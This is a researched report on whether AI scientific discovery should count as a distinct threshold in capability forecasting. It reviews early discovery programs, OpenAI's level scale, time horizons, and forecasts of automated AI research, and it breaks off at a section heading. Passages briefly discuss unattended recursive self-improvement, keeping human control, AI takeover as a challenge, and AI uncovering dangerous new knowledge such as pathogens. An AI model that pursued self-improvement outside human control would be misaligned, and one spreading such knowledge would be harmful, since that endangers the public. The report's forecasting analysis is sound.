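# AI scientific discovery as a threshold in capability forecasting

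## What a capability threshold is, and how scientific discovery came to be proposed as one

Capability forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and by when. Forecasters extend measured trends, ask experts and model the pace of research, and AI companies and governments use the resulting dates to decide what to prepare for and how soon. Some forecasters treat the ability to make scientific discoveries as a separate threshold, with its own date and consequences. Others think that threshold is in the wrong place, or that no single threshold is worth setting. In this report, an AI discovery is a new, correct and significant result to which an AI system made the main intellectual contribution.

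Forecasts tied to specific dates quickly become outdated in this field. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a set of predictions for 2026 on 14 January of that year. Cotra revisited them ten months early on the blog Planned Obsolescence, because the ones about software engineering already looked much too conservative. If such forecasts can fail that fast, forecasters have some reason to look for another kind of marker, events that would be informative whenever they happened.

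### Milestones and thresholds

A milestone is a defined event whose date can be forecast. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the leading conjecture about the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Milestone* page lists the result as a milestone, and the label fits because it is clear what happened and when.

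A threshold is a level of capability that changes what people should expect next or what they should do. A child's first word is a milestone that parents record, but it doesn't change how they run the household. Being able to open the front door is a threshold, because the parents then need a second lock. One event can be both a milestone and a threshold. A threshold can also pass unnoticed, since the child may have been able to reach the handle for a week before trying it.

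Much of the current argument over AI policy concerns thresholds in this sense. Several companies publish safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to the capability levels their models reach. At the end of November 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its co-founder Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligent systems become, and to have safeguards in place before each step up. Such a rule needs steps that people can tell apart, and scientific discovery is one candidate.

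### Four terms

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code, search and databases. Researchers now also run agents in large groups, called swarms, in which some agents direct or check others.

A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers time human experts on many tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success depends on the human time, and find the length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in far less time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers,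 doubling about every 3.6 months.

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. People still have to confirm that the statement written in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down as it gets closer to systems capable of this.

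### Early discovery programs

The wish to automate science is nearly as old as AI research. *A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) begins in 1965, when Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist working on NASA's search for life beyond Earth, took a problem to the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum at Stanford University. A mass spectrometer, which identifies a substance from the masses of its fragments, might one day go to Mars, where no chemist would be present to interpret the readings.

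Their program, DENDRAL, searched for molecular structures that could have produced a given spectrum. The difficulty was the number of candidates, so chemists, including Carl Djerassi, supplied rules about which bonds can form and how molecules break apart. With those rules, the program could discard most structures without examining them. The general-purpose problem solvers of the time had not been enough for real scientific work. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), DENDRAL reached expert-level performance in its specialty, and an extension, Meta-DENDRAL, later learned rules of its own from examples.

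BACON had a more philosophical purpose. Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues wanted to know whether discovery itself could be broken into steps that a computer could follow. BACON took tables of numbers and looked for combinations that stayed constant. When two quantities rose together it tried their ratio, and when one rose as the other fell it tried their product. Given each planet's distance from the sun, *D*, and the time of its orbit, *P*, the search runs like this:

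- *D* and *P* rise together, so try *D*/*P*.
- *D*/*P* falls as *D* rises, so multiply them, which gives *D*²/*P*.
- *D*²/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so multiply again, which gives *D*³/*P*².

The last quantity is the same for every planet. That is Kepler's third law, which Kepler published in 1619.

Neither DENDRAL nor BACON is known for making an AI discovery in the sense used here. Chemists chose DENDRAL's problems and supplied most of its knowledge. BACON's best-known results were laws that scientists already knew, which it recovered from data in which people had picked out the relevant quantities. But BACON did make it harder to argue that no procedure could find a scientific law.

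In 2009, Ross King and colleagues presented Adam, a robotic system that discovered something new about yeast genes. Adam formed hypotheses about which genes have which functions, chose experiments to distinguish between these hypotheses, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and revised its estimates based on the results. King describes it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. That is its builder's own claim, though human scientists did confirm Adam's conclusions. Adam was a milestone but not much of a threshold, because it worked in one narrow, highly structured area of biology. A forecaster could have learned of it in 2009 without having to revise many expectations about AI in general.

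### The Nobel Turing Challenge

In *Nobel Turing Challenge* (2021), the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed that researchers develop AI scientists capable of "autonomously carrying out research to make major scientific discoveries" and of winning a Nobel Prize by 2050. He wanted a target that would be harder to dismiss. Semafor's *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict* (2025) dates the challenge to 2016. Kitano had published the rationale in an earlier article and formulated the challenge under its present name in 2021.

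Kitano set two goals for the AI scientist. The first is to do research with a high degree of autonomy and make discoveries at scale. The second is to choose research topics strategically and be able to explain the value of its findings and the methods and reasoning behind them. According to Semafor, a discovery counts only if the AI oversees the whole project, from forming the hypothesis to analysing the data. This rules out much celebrated work in which a model made a prediction and people did the rest.

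The prize in Kitano's proposal is a symbol. Kitano says explicitly that the value lies in machines that make discoveries continuously, and that one discovery would not be enough. The proposal therefore includes both a milestone and a threshold, which forecasters need to distinguish. The milestone is winning the prize, which a committee would announce, and the threshold is a steady flow of major discoveries, which would be much harder to date.

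Predictions of the date have moved earlier. King, one of the challenge's organisers, told Nature it was "almost certain" that AI systems would become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, and by August 2026 judged progress to be ahead of schedule. As an organiser, King has reasons to be hopeful, and the same survey found no existing system with the breadth, depth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist.

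### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its employees a five-level scale for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as an autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Level 4 was "Innovators", directly above "Agents". Bloomberg broke the story, and there are two published versions of the wording. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the definitions from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced, while NDTV's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving* carries Bloomberg's own description.

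| Level | OpenAI's document, from Axios | Bloomberg's description, from NDTV |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | Can interact with people in conversational language |
| 2. Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3. Agents | "systems that can take actions" | Can spend several days acting for a user |
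| 4. Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | Can come up with new innovations |
| 5. Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | Can do the work of an organization |

The two descriptions of level 4 differ greatly. A good search engine could count as a system that aids in invention, as arguably could DENDRAL in the 1960s, but a system that comes up with innovations has to do the inventing itself. Neither description mentions scientific discovery by name, so anyone who cites the scale as a forecast of AI discovery is adding that interpretation themselves.

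The scale was a work in progress, and it drew criticism at once. In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) pointed out that the scale left out AGI, which OpenAI was supposed to be tracking, and asked whether AGI belonged at level 4, at level 5 or beyond. The answer mattered commercially because, under OpenAI's structure at the time, the board decided when the company had attained AGI, and its licences to Microsoft did not cover such a system. AGI was therefore a threshold with a legal consequence, though vaguely defined, whereas no published account of the scale mentioned an action tied to level 4.

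Not every scale of AI progress has a level for invention. The levels that researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in 2023 run from "emerging" to "superhuman" and rank systems by how well they perform compared with people. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has a five-level scale for each of several capabilities, with what AI has already achieved at the lower levels and what remains difficult at the upper ones. OpenAI put innovators above agents, and so claimed that AI would act on people's behalf before it took the further step of inventing things.

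Events have matched the predicted order of the levels better than the predicted size of the step from level 3 to level 4. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, by Gusev and Bernal Neira of Purdue University (2026), describes giving swarms of off-the-shelf coding agents a short statement of scope, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make real progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had written notes, formal proofs and drafts as long as a full paper, on five subjects in optimization theory and the physical sciences. The two researchers had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimated that a full review would take them months, and some of the results may turn out not to be new. If the results hold up, the move from level 3 to level 4 in theoretical fields may have consisted largely of giving existing agents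 research problems to work on.

### What "nearing discovery" means now

In mathematics, it is out of date to describe AI as approaching discovery, because models have already made discoveries that mathematicians are still working to understand. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a version checked in Lean. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company described its new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

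Laboratory science faces three obstacles that Kitano described in 2021 when comparing science with board games. The space of possible hypotheses is open-ended, scientific descriptions are often imprecise, and testing an idea usually requires an experiment, which takes time and money. A proof checker removes the third obstacle for mathematics, but no equivalent exists for a drug or a material. In these fields, "nearing discovery" usually means that a system can propose a hypothesis worth testing, or run a cycle of experiments within limits that people have set. King rates systems' autonomy from 0 to 5, partly so that people don't mistake these abilities for the whole job of a scientist.

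OpenAI describes its goals for automating AI research as jobs. In September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. The two differ mostly in judgement, where current models lag. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the training methods behind the gains in coding and mathematics are harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

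A forecast that gives a single date for "AI scientific discovery" therefore combines one milestone that has been reached, one that has been partly reached and one that companies have set a target date for.

### Three tests and three views

Whether scientific discovery should be its own threshold depends on what the threshold is for. The following tests are original to this report, and later sections apply them.

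1. People can recognise when AI has reached the threshold.
2. Reaching it is evidence about later progress that existing trends do not already provide.
3. It calls for different action.

A proposed threshold can fail to be useful in three ways. First, people may be unable to agree on whether AI has crossed it, which is roughly the problem with a finding that a human team and a model produced together. Second, existing trends, such as the time horizon, may already predict when AI will cross it. If AI proves a famous theorem at about the time the trend predicts, the proof is a fine achievement but little new evidence. Third, the precautions that the threshold is meant to trigger may already be in place, so crossing it leaves nothing more to do.

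A capability that nobody can detect fails the first test, even though it may matter enormously, because a forecaster can't usefully put a date on it. The second test is the hardest to apply, because it requires some idea of what a forecaster would have predicted from the trend alone.

One view is that discovery is a distinct threshold, because AI that produces new knowledge will affect the world differently from AI that performs known tasks. OpenAI expressed a similar view in November 2025, when it forecast very small discoveries for 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. A rival view puts the threshold at automated AI research, where gains would feed back into every other capability. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, accordingly forecast the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers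 alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Sceptics of both views hold that no single threshold can matter so much, since AI capabilities advance unevenly and societies take up new technology gradually, as they did the printing press and the internet.

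## The case for treating discovery as a threshold of its own

On 6 November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected AI in 2026 to be "capable of making very small discoveries". For 2028 and beyond, it was "pretty confident we will have systems that can make more significant discoveries", though it said it could be wrong. It did not define either kind of discovery or give a forecast for 2027.

OpenAI said the forecast reflected its own research progress. Within a few years, AI had gone from doing software tasks that take a person seconds to doing ones that take more than an hour, and the company expected it to handle tasks of days or weeks soon. The cost of a given level of intelligence had fallen by a factor of about 40 each year. Systems that could win very hard intellectual competitions seemed to OpenAI "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%".

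A forecaster could still follow the trend in task length without treating discovery as a separate threshold. The reason to separate it is that OpenAI expected systems able to discover new knowledge to matter more widely, writing that they "are likely to have a significant impact on the world". Earlier in the same statement, it said that not much about the world changed when AI passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a computer has to converse like a person. On this account, human-like conversation was only a milestone, while discovery would also be a threshold. But OpenAI also counted systems that discover things "by making people more effective", as a better microscope does, and it expected daily life to feel "surprisingly constant" for some years.

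OpenAI took the argument no further. A fuller version, which draws on other writers as well, has four steps:

1. Tests with known answers can't measure ability beyond what people know.
2. Discoveries add to the knowledge that other fields draw on, so their effects spread.
3. New knowledge may be dangerous in ways that nobody has screened for.
4. Success at discovery in one field may be a sign that success in others is close.

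### Measuring ability beyond what people know

A benchmark, or standard test for AI models, is usually a set of questions whose answers the examiners already have. Once a model gets everything right, its successor can be far better and still get the same score. Time horizons have a different limit, because someone has to time skilled humans on the tasks, and nobody can do that for a task that would take centuries. OpenAI admitted that it did "not know how to think about" systems capable of such a task. Open problems avoid both limits, and Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has built a benchmark out of them called FrontierMath: Open Problems.

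Forecasters can test for the ability to discover even though an answer key can't contain what nobody knows. Some tests have no answer key and no maximum score, such as measuring how fast a model masters a video game that is new to it. Others use known answers that were left out of the model's training data. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests asking how fast an AI trained only on data from before 1700 could work out general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. A model that managed it would have shown that it can discover things, even though people already knew the result.

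Someone who prefers real discoveries could answer that these scores are hard to interpret. A government can't tell what a model can do from a faster time on a video game, whereas a solved problem shows that the model succeeded where experts had failed. That holds only if experts had tried, and many problems stay open because few people have worked on them. It is easier to find out how much effort people had already put into a famous conjecture than into an obscure point in soil chemistry. So there is good reason to track discoveries alongside other tests, but not yet to base a threshold on them.

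### Knowledge that other fields can use

A finished task mostly helps whoever asked for it, while a new method can help thousands of laboratories. This difference underlies a forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024 that AI could give the world "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years".

Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. These discoveries are usually tools for measuring living things or intervening in them, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Amodei thinks they depend more on ingenuity than on money or luck, because the same few researchers often make several of them, frequently on small projects that others thought unpromising. Many could also have come earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s that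 CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used as a general gene editor. Since most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many AI systems could pursue them in parallel. Amodei guesses that AI could increase the rate of discovery at least tenfold, which would fit 50 years of progress into five, or 100 into ten.

Amodei doesn't expect a hundredfold increase, because experiments take time and some have to follow others. Sceptical biologists go further and say AI can analyse data better but can't produce more of it or improve its quality. Amodei replies that he means a virtual biologist that would design experiments, direct laboratory robots or human staff, and invent new ways of measuring. He thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators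 approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, but this only partly supports his view, because infections were so common that the trials soon had enough cases to compare. Even a very good drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease would need a long trial, because the illness develops slowly.

A bolder version of the claim reached investors in November 2026. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei said in a video marketing Anthropic's shares that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, said it was impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years.

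Amodei was more careful in his essay. He allowed that some rare cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse. He also counted his timeline only from the arrival of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026 that such systems might arrive within one to two years. Five to ten years after that would be between 2032 and 2038, so "less than a decade" is possible on his assumptions, but most of them would have to turn out well. *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that, three months before the video, Amodei conceded that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including Anthropic, was that they had not yet kept their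 big promises to benefit the world.

Every part of the forecast can be tested empirically. Historians of biology could check how much progress came from a few tools, and anyone can count the new tools that AI systems invent. In early 2026, laboratories were using AI for more modest work. Fortune (2026) describes elite research institutes using agents built on Anthropic's models to relieve bottlenecks in analysis, annotation and coordination. That can save years, but Amodei's arithmetic depends on AI inventing new tools comparable to CRISPR.

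Amodei's reasoning also puts the threshold later than the first AI discovery. He treats AlphaFold, the protein-structure system whose creators won a Nobel Prize, as a proof of principle in a narrow domain. The consequences he describes would follow from a steady supply of broadly useful methods, which is close to the threshold in Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge.

### Dangers that nobody has screened for

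A company can test whether its model helps people make pathogens that biologists already know are dangerous, but it can't write such a test for a danger nobody has thought of. A system that makes discoveries might find one. In its statement, OpenAI mentions bioterrorism and self-improving AI as areas where governments may need to coordinate, but it doesn't separate known dangers from new ones. Amodei warned in his January essay that a "country of geniuses in a data center" might be the most serious threat to national security in a century.

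Nuclear fission is a precedent. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were doing radiochemistry in Berlin in 1938 when they found evidence that uranium nuclei can split, and the first nuclear weapon exploded less than seven years later.

However, a model can be dangerous well before it discovers anything. Known pathogens and hacking techniques do enough harm that a rule that waited for discovery would start too late. New biological dangers would also depend on the same slow experiments that hold back Amodei's cures, but someone building a weapon can ignore the safety requirements and regulatory approval that a cure needs. Some discoveries don't need a laboratory at all. For example, an attacker can use a new software flaw the day it is found.

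Evidence can settle only part of this. Investigators could count how many serious incidents involved new knowledge, but nobody has seen the worst case, and looking for it would itself be dangerous. If the worry is justified, lists of forbidden topics would not be enough, and someone would have to review a system's new results before they circulated.

### Mathematics as an early sign

Earlier in 2026, Patel would probably have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he said he now thought AI as good as the best human AI researchers was only a couple of years off, and possibly only a couple of months. He expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

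One of Patel's major reasons was the pace of progress in mathematics, though he also cited signs that AI was already speeding up work inside AI companies. By his account, a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by autumn 2026 it had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize.

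Two years earlier, Patel had asked Amodei why language models, which know about so many fields, didn't connect ideas and make new discoveries. The results in mathematics were the kind of discovery he had asked about, which makes them better evidence than a feat that merely surprised him. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is less impressed by that month's shortened forecasts and thinks many people were making up for their own earlier failure to update. He is mainly criticizing people who had waited for METR to confirm what AI companies were already reporting about their internal progress, so his criticism applies less to the mathematical part of Patel's reasoning.

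Patel argues that success in mathematics should carry over to AI research because both reward persistence and the ability to connect known ideas, and both let a system check its own attempts. An AI company can train a model in a new way and measure whether it improved, without a theory of why. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues that someone could have invented it two years earlier because its central mechanism, attention, was already in use.

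This is close to what Amodei says about CRISPR, and both examples benefit from hindsight. People remember the combination that worked and forget the ones that looked just as promising and failed. A system that can test thousands of combinations doesn't need to pick the right one in advance if each test takes little time and money. That is true of much mathematics, less true of training large models, and rarely true of experiments on animals.

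The philosopher Toby Ord objects that mathematics requires asking the right questions as well as proving things. More mathematical statements would fit on a single line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine working through them, even if it could prove any true statement in a microsecond, would not reach the unit distance problem before the stars burned out. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this skill, and that AI research needs it less, since companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or models smarter. This answer is fair for AI research, but not for fields where choosing the question is much of the job. Judging a new concept can also be slow. In Patel's interview with Grant Sanderson, who runs the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, they discussed how it can take a century to verify a conceptual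 breakthrough.

Cindy Wu challenges Patel's account of AI research. She points out that researchers have to define a measure that a system can't game before they can improve on it, and that defining such measures is much of the work of building general AI. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text held back from its training. He adds that improvements tend to spread, as with the transformer, which was built for translation but also proved good at generating images. But he concedes that current AI is worse than humans at almost everything, and that a model able to solve Millennium Prize problems still can't edit his videos.

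Patel therefore claims that a model which proves theorems will soon be a good AI researcher, and that the better AI it builds will do the chemistry. He doesn't claim that the theorem-proving model will itself soon be a good chemist. On this argument, discovery in mathematics is an early warning, and the large consequences come with automated AI research.

Informed people still disagree about whether the evidence so far shows that the warning is reliable. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) summarises a discussion held two weeks after his essay. Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. An AI-made training advance as important as the transformer would do more to settle their disagreement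 than another AI-proved theorem.

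## The case that the threshold that matters is automated AI research

Some forecasters think the threshold should be automated AI research rather than scientific discovery in general, because advances in AI research help build the next model. A training advance as important as the transformer would make the next model more capable, and that model could then help find a still better training method. A theorem rarely helps build the next model, and a new enzyme would not improve it, even if the enzyme is valuable in medicine or industry.

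### The argument from feedback

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the stages by which an AI company improves its models. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the ideas that worked into the main training run. A failure at any stage can hold up all the others. A model that is good at this work shortens the wait for its successor, and if the successor is better at it, the next wait is shorter still. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, this could lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, though that has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

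Feedback doesn't guarantee that progress speeds up. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. If the difficulty grows faster than AI adds to the supply of researchers, progress will slow even with AI doing all the research. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues from empirical evidence that feedback could overcome these diminishing returns and make AI progress much faster.

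Some discoveries outside AI research also feed back into AI development. A better material for computer chips would help build the next model, though it might take years to get from the laboratory to the factory. Cotra, the METR forecaster, allows for this by treating AI production as a separate field, which covers chips, the factories and equipment that make them, and the power plants that run them. She expects AI research and AI production to set the pace for every other field.

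Not all progress in AI comes from discoveries. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says that much of it currently comes from fairly uninteresting research that needs few new ideas. Engineers with mediocre judgement could speed up this research a lot if they were fast enough. AI could therefore start the feedback loop without making a discovery in the sense used here, and a forecaster watching only for discoveries would miss it.

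If the feedback is strong, progress after the threshold will be faster than any trend measured before it, so forecasters have a reason to mark the threshold separately. Strong feedback would also call for different action. OpenAI says that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, and that whether to proceed must depend on keeping human control. The harder problem is defining automated AI research so that people can tell when it has arrived.

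### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra points out that definitions matter more as the date gets closer. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. She defines three levels by asking what would happen to a field if all the people, or all the AI systems, suddenly disappeared from it:

- At adequacy, removing the people no longer stops progress completely, though it may still be a disaster.
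- At parity, removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people.
- At supremacy, removing the people would speed progress up.

By this standard, no major sector of the economy has ever reached adequacy. If every farm worker vanished, food production would stop, while farmers who gave up their machines would probably lose well over 90% of their yields. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines need each other. Chess is past supremacy, because a person paired with a chess computer can match another computer only by deferring to the machine on every move.

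The following figures are invented. They show a field in which people working without AI make 100 units of progress a year.

| Stage | People and AI together | AI alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 130 | 0 | 100 |
| Adequacy | 150 | 3 | 100 |
| Parity | 300 | 110 | 100 |
| Full automation, on Cotra's earlier definition | 600 | 480 | 100 |
| Supremacy | 1,000 | 1,050 | 100 |

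At adequacy, removing the people cuts this field's progress by 98%. At parity, removing them cuts it by 63% and removing the AI cuts it by 67%, so the AI matters slightly more, but removing either one would badly hurt the field. By the last row, people are getting in the way, and removing them increases progress by 5%.

The fourth row uses a definition from Cotra's predictions of January 2026. She counted AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and see its progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25%. In the example, progress slows by 20%. She called the 25% figure fairly arbitrary and later placed the definition somewhat beyond parity. She imagined people setting broad research goals that would take a team years, and thousands of agents running the experiments. In January she gave this a 10% chance by the end of the year, and thought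 that without its human staff a company's progress would basically stop.

When Cotra set out the three levels later in 2026, she still thought AIs were short of adequacy in AI research. She thought agents left to themselves would probably get stuck, and progress would end within weeks. She expected them to reach adequacy within a couple of years and parity about two years after that. At parity, a company would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, and she expected this to bring supremacy within another year. Redwood Research gives her median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production.

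The Redwood researcher's median forecast for parity in AI research is early 2031. He defines parity by comparing the removal of all the people with a return to the AI of 2020, which makes it clearer what "removing the AI" means. His test for full automation is much stricter than Cotra's, since it requires that losing all the people would slow progress by only about 5%. Even so, he puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%, compared with 30% for parity. These probabilities are so close that he must expect the later stages to follow quickly if parity comes that soon.

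Subtracting one median from another in such forecasts usually overestimates how long a stage will last. Each stage has some chance of taking a very long time, and those chances accumulate, which pushes the later medians further out. The Redwood researcher's medians for parity and for AI that outperforms top experts in every field are about three and a half years apart, but if parity arrives before 2035, his median wait between the two is only about 1.75 years.

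All these forecasts are already old, and Cotra may no longer hold her earlier median of 2030. On 6 November, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

### OpenAI's two targets

OpenAI defines its targets by the job a system can do. In October 2025 Altman announced the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, added this was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI".

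The intern is fairly clearly defined as a system that does well-specified tasks under human direction, including some that would take a person a few days. OpenAI judged by its own measurements that it had met this target on time.

The definition of the AI researcher is less settled. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quotes the original description, a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". In September 2026 OpenAI described a researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) describes a system that chooses its own questions. A system that delivers large projects on questions chosen by people would fit the original description but not this one.

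Neither target corresponds to one of Cotra's levels. People direct the intern by definition, so building one would reveal little about what would happen if they left. An automated researcher under supervision might be well past parity, or it might still be short of adequacy if its supervisors regularly rescued it from dead ends. OpenAI could therefore meet its 2028 target without anyone learning whether AI research could continue without people. But the targets are easier to test than Cotra's levels, because a company can give a system the job and check whether it does it, while no company will remove its whole research staff as a test.

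### Whether anyone would notice

Cotra concedes that when AI systems reach adequacy, the point where they can only just do research alone, they will do it far worse than a team that includes people, so nobody will have a reason to hand the research over to them. She said she wouldn't be completely shocked to learn that AI research had already passed this level. Tens of thousands of agents writing huge amounts of terrible code might move the field forward a little over several years.

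The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how close research is to full automation. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that some observers see AI's growing role at the leading companies as evidence that fully automated research is on the way. That may be so, but farm machinery does most of the work of growing food, and farming is still nowhere near adequacy. A better test is whether the work would stop without some task that only people can do.

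Judgement is the most likely candidate. Early in 2026 the Redwood researcher let agents work almost alone on two huge software projects, each of which would take people between 3 and 30 years. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, they made as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. The software projects were easier because an agent could write tests, run them cheaply and keep fixing whatever failed. AI research often requires running expensive experiments, or deciding whether an idea is worth one.

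Models have improved since then, but a more recent result is similar. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which is one of the stages in OpenAI's description of research. Newsroom America reported in November that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. This makes it less likely that AI research has reached parity, but it doesn't rule out adequacy, which requires only some progress, however slow and wasteful.

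A company could test for adequacy on a small scale by letting agents use a share of its computers for six months without human help. But this would be an unattended attempt at recursive self-improvement, which is what many safety researchers most want to prevent.

Parity should be easier to notice, because by then research would probably be moving much faster. But measuring it still requires estimating how fast a company would move without its AI, and staff estimates are unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how the company's staff used AI models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are poorly calibrated on such questions.

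METR also criticised Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The same objection applies to using full automation as the threshold. In the invented example above, progress has already tripled by parity and is six times as fast by full automation, so a government that waited for either would have missed much of the acceleration. This may already be happening. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found in November that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI, while the company still employed human researchers. The speed of progress may therefore be a better guide to when to act than whether the company could do without its staff.

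### Discoveries that need no feedback

An antibiotic saves the same number of lives whether or not the system that found it can improve itself. The harm a discovery does is also independent of self-improvement. Pachocki warned in September that the risk of AI helping to engineer pathogens was growing. That risk depends on what a model can do for someone with a laboratory. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists "highly destructive technologies" as a separate challenge from AI takeover.

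Defenders of the feedback view can answer that most such discoveries will come after AI research is automated, because they expect better AI to speed up biology, chemistry and everything else. On this view, the date that matters most to a biologist is still the date for AI research. This is plausible as a claim about the number of discoveries, but it is less reassuring about danger, because one new pathogen could kill a great many people before AI research reaches parity.

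Changes in the physical world may also come later. Cotra expects systems produced by automated AI research to learn new skills, including how to operate robots and run mines, from far less data than today's models need. But people or machines would still have to build the robots and install AI in enough places, which is partly why her median for parity in production is later than her median for research. Clinical trials would still take time, so a health ministry planning for new medicines would need a separate forecast for biology even if Cotra is right about AI research.

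## The case against any single threshold

A planner who needs a separate forecast for new medicines may also need separate forecasts for batteries, crops and chemicals. Some sceptics go further and conclude that AI discovery is a slow, uneven shift with no threshold worth forecasting. They make three arguments, which are easy to confuse. The first is that adoption, testing and institutions set the pace of AI's effects, however fast the models improve. The second is that nobody has yet built an AI system suited to doing natural science on its own. The third is that AI has passed celebrated milestones before without disrupting daily life. An AI proof of a famous theorem might weaken one of these arguments without affecting the others.

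### AI as a normal technology

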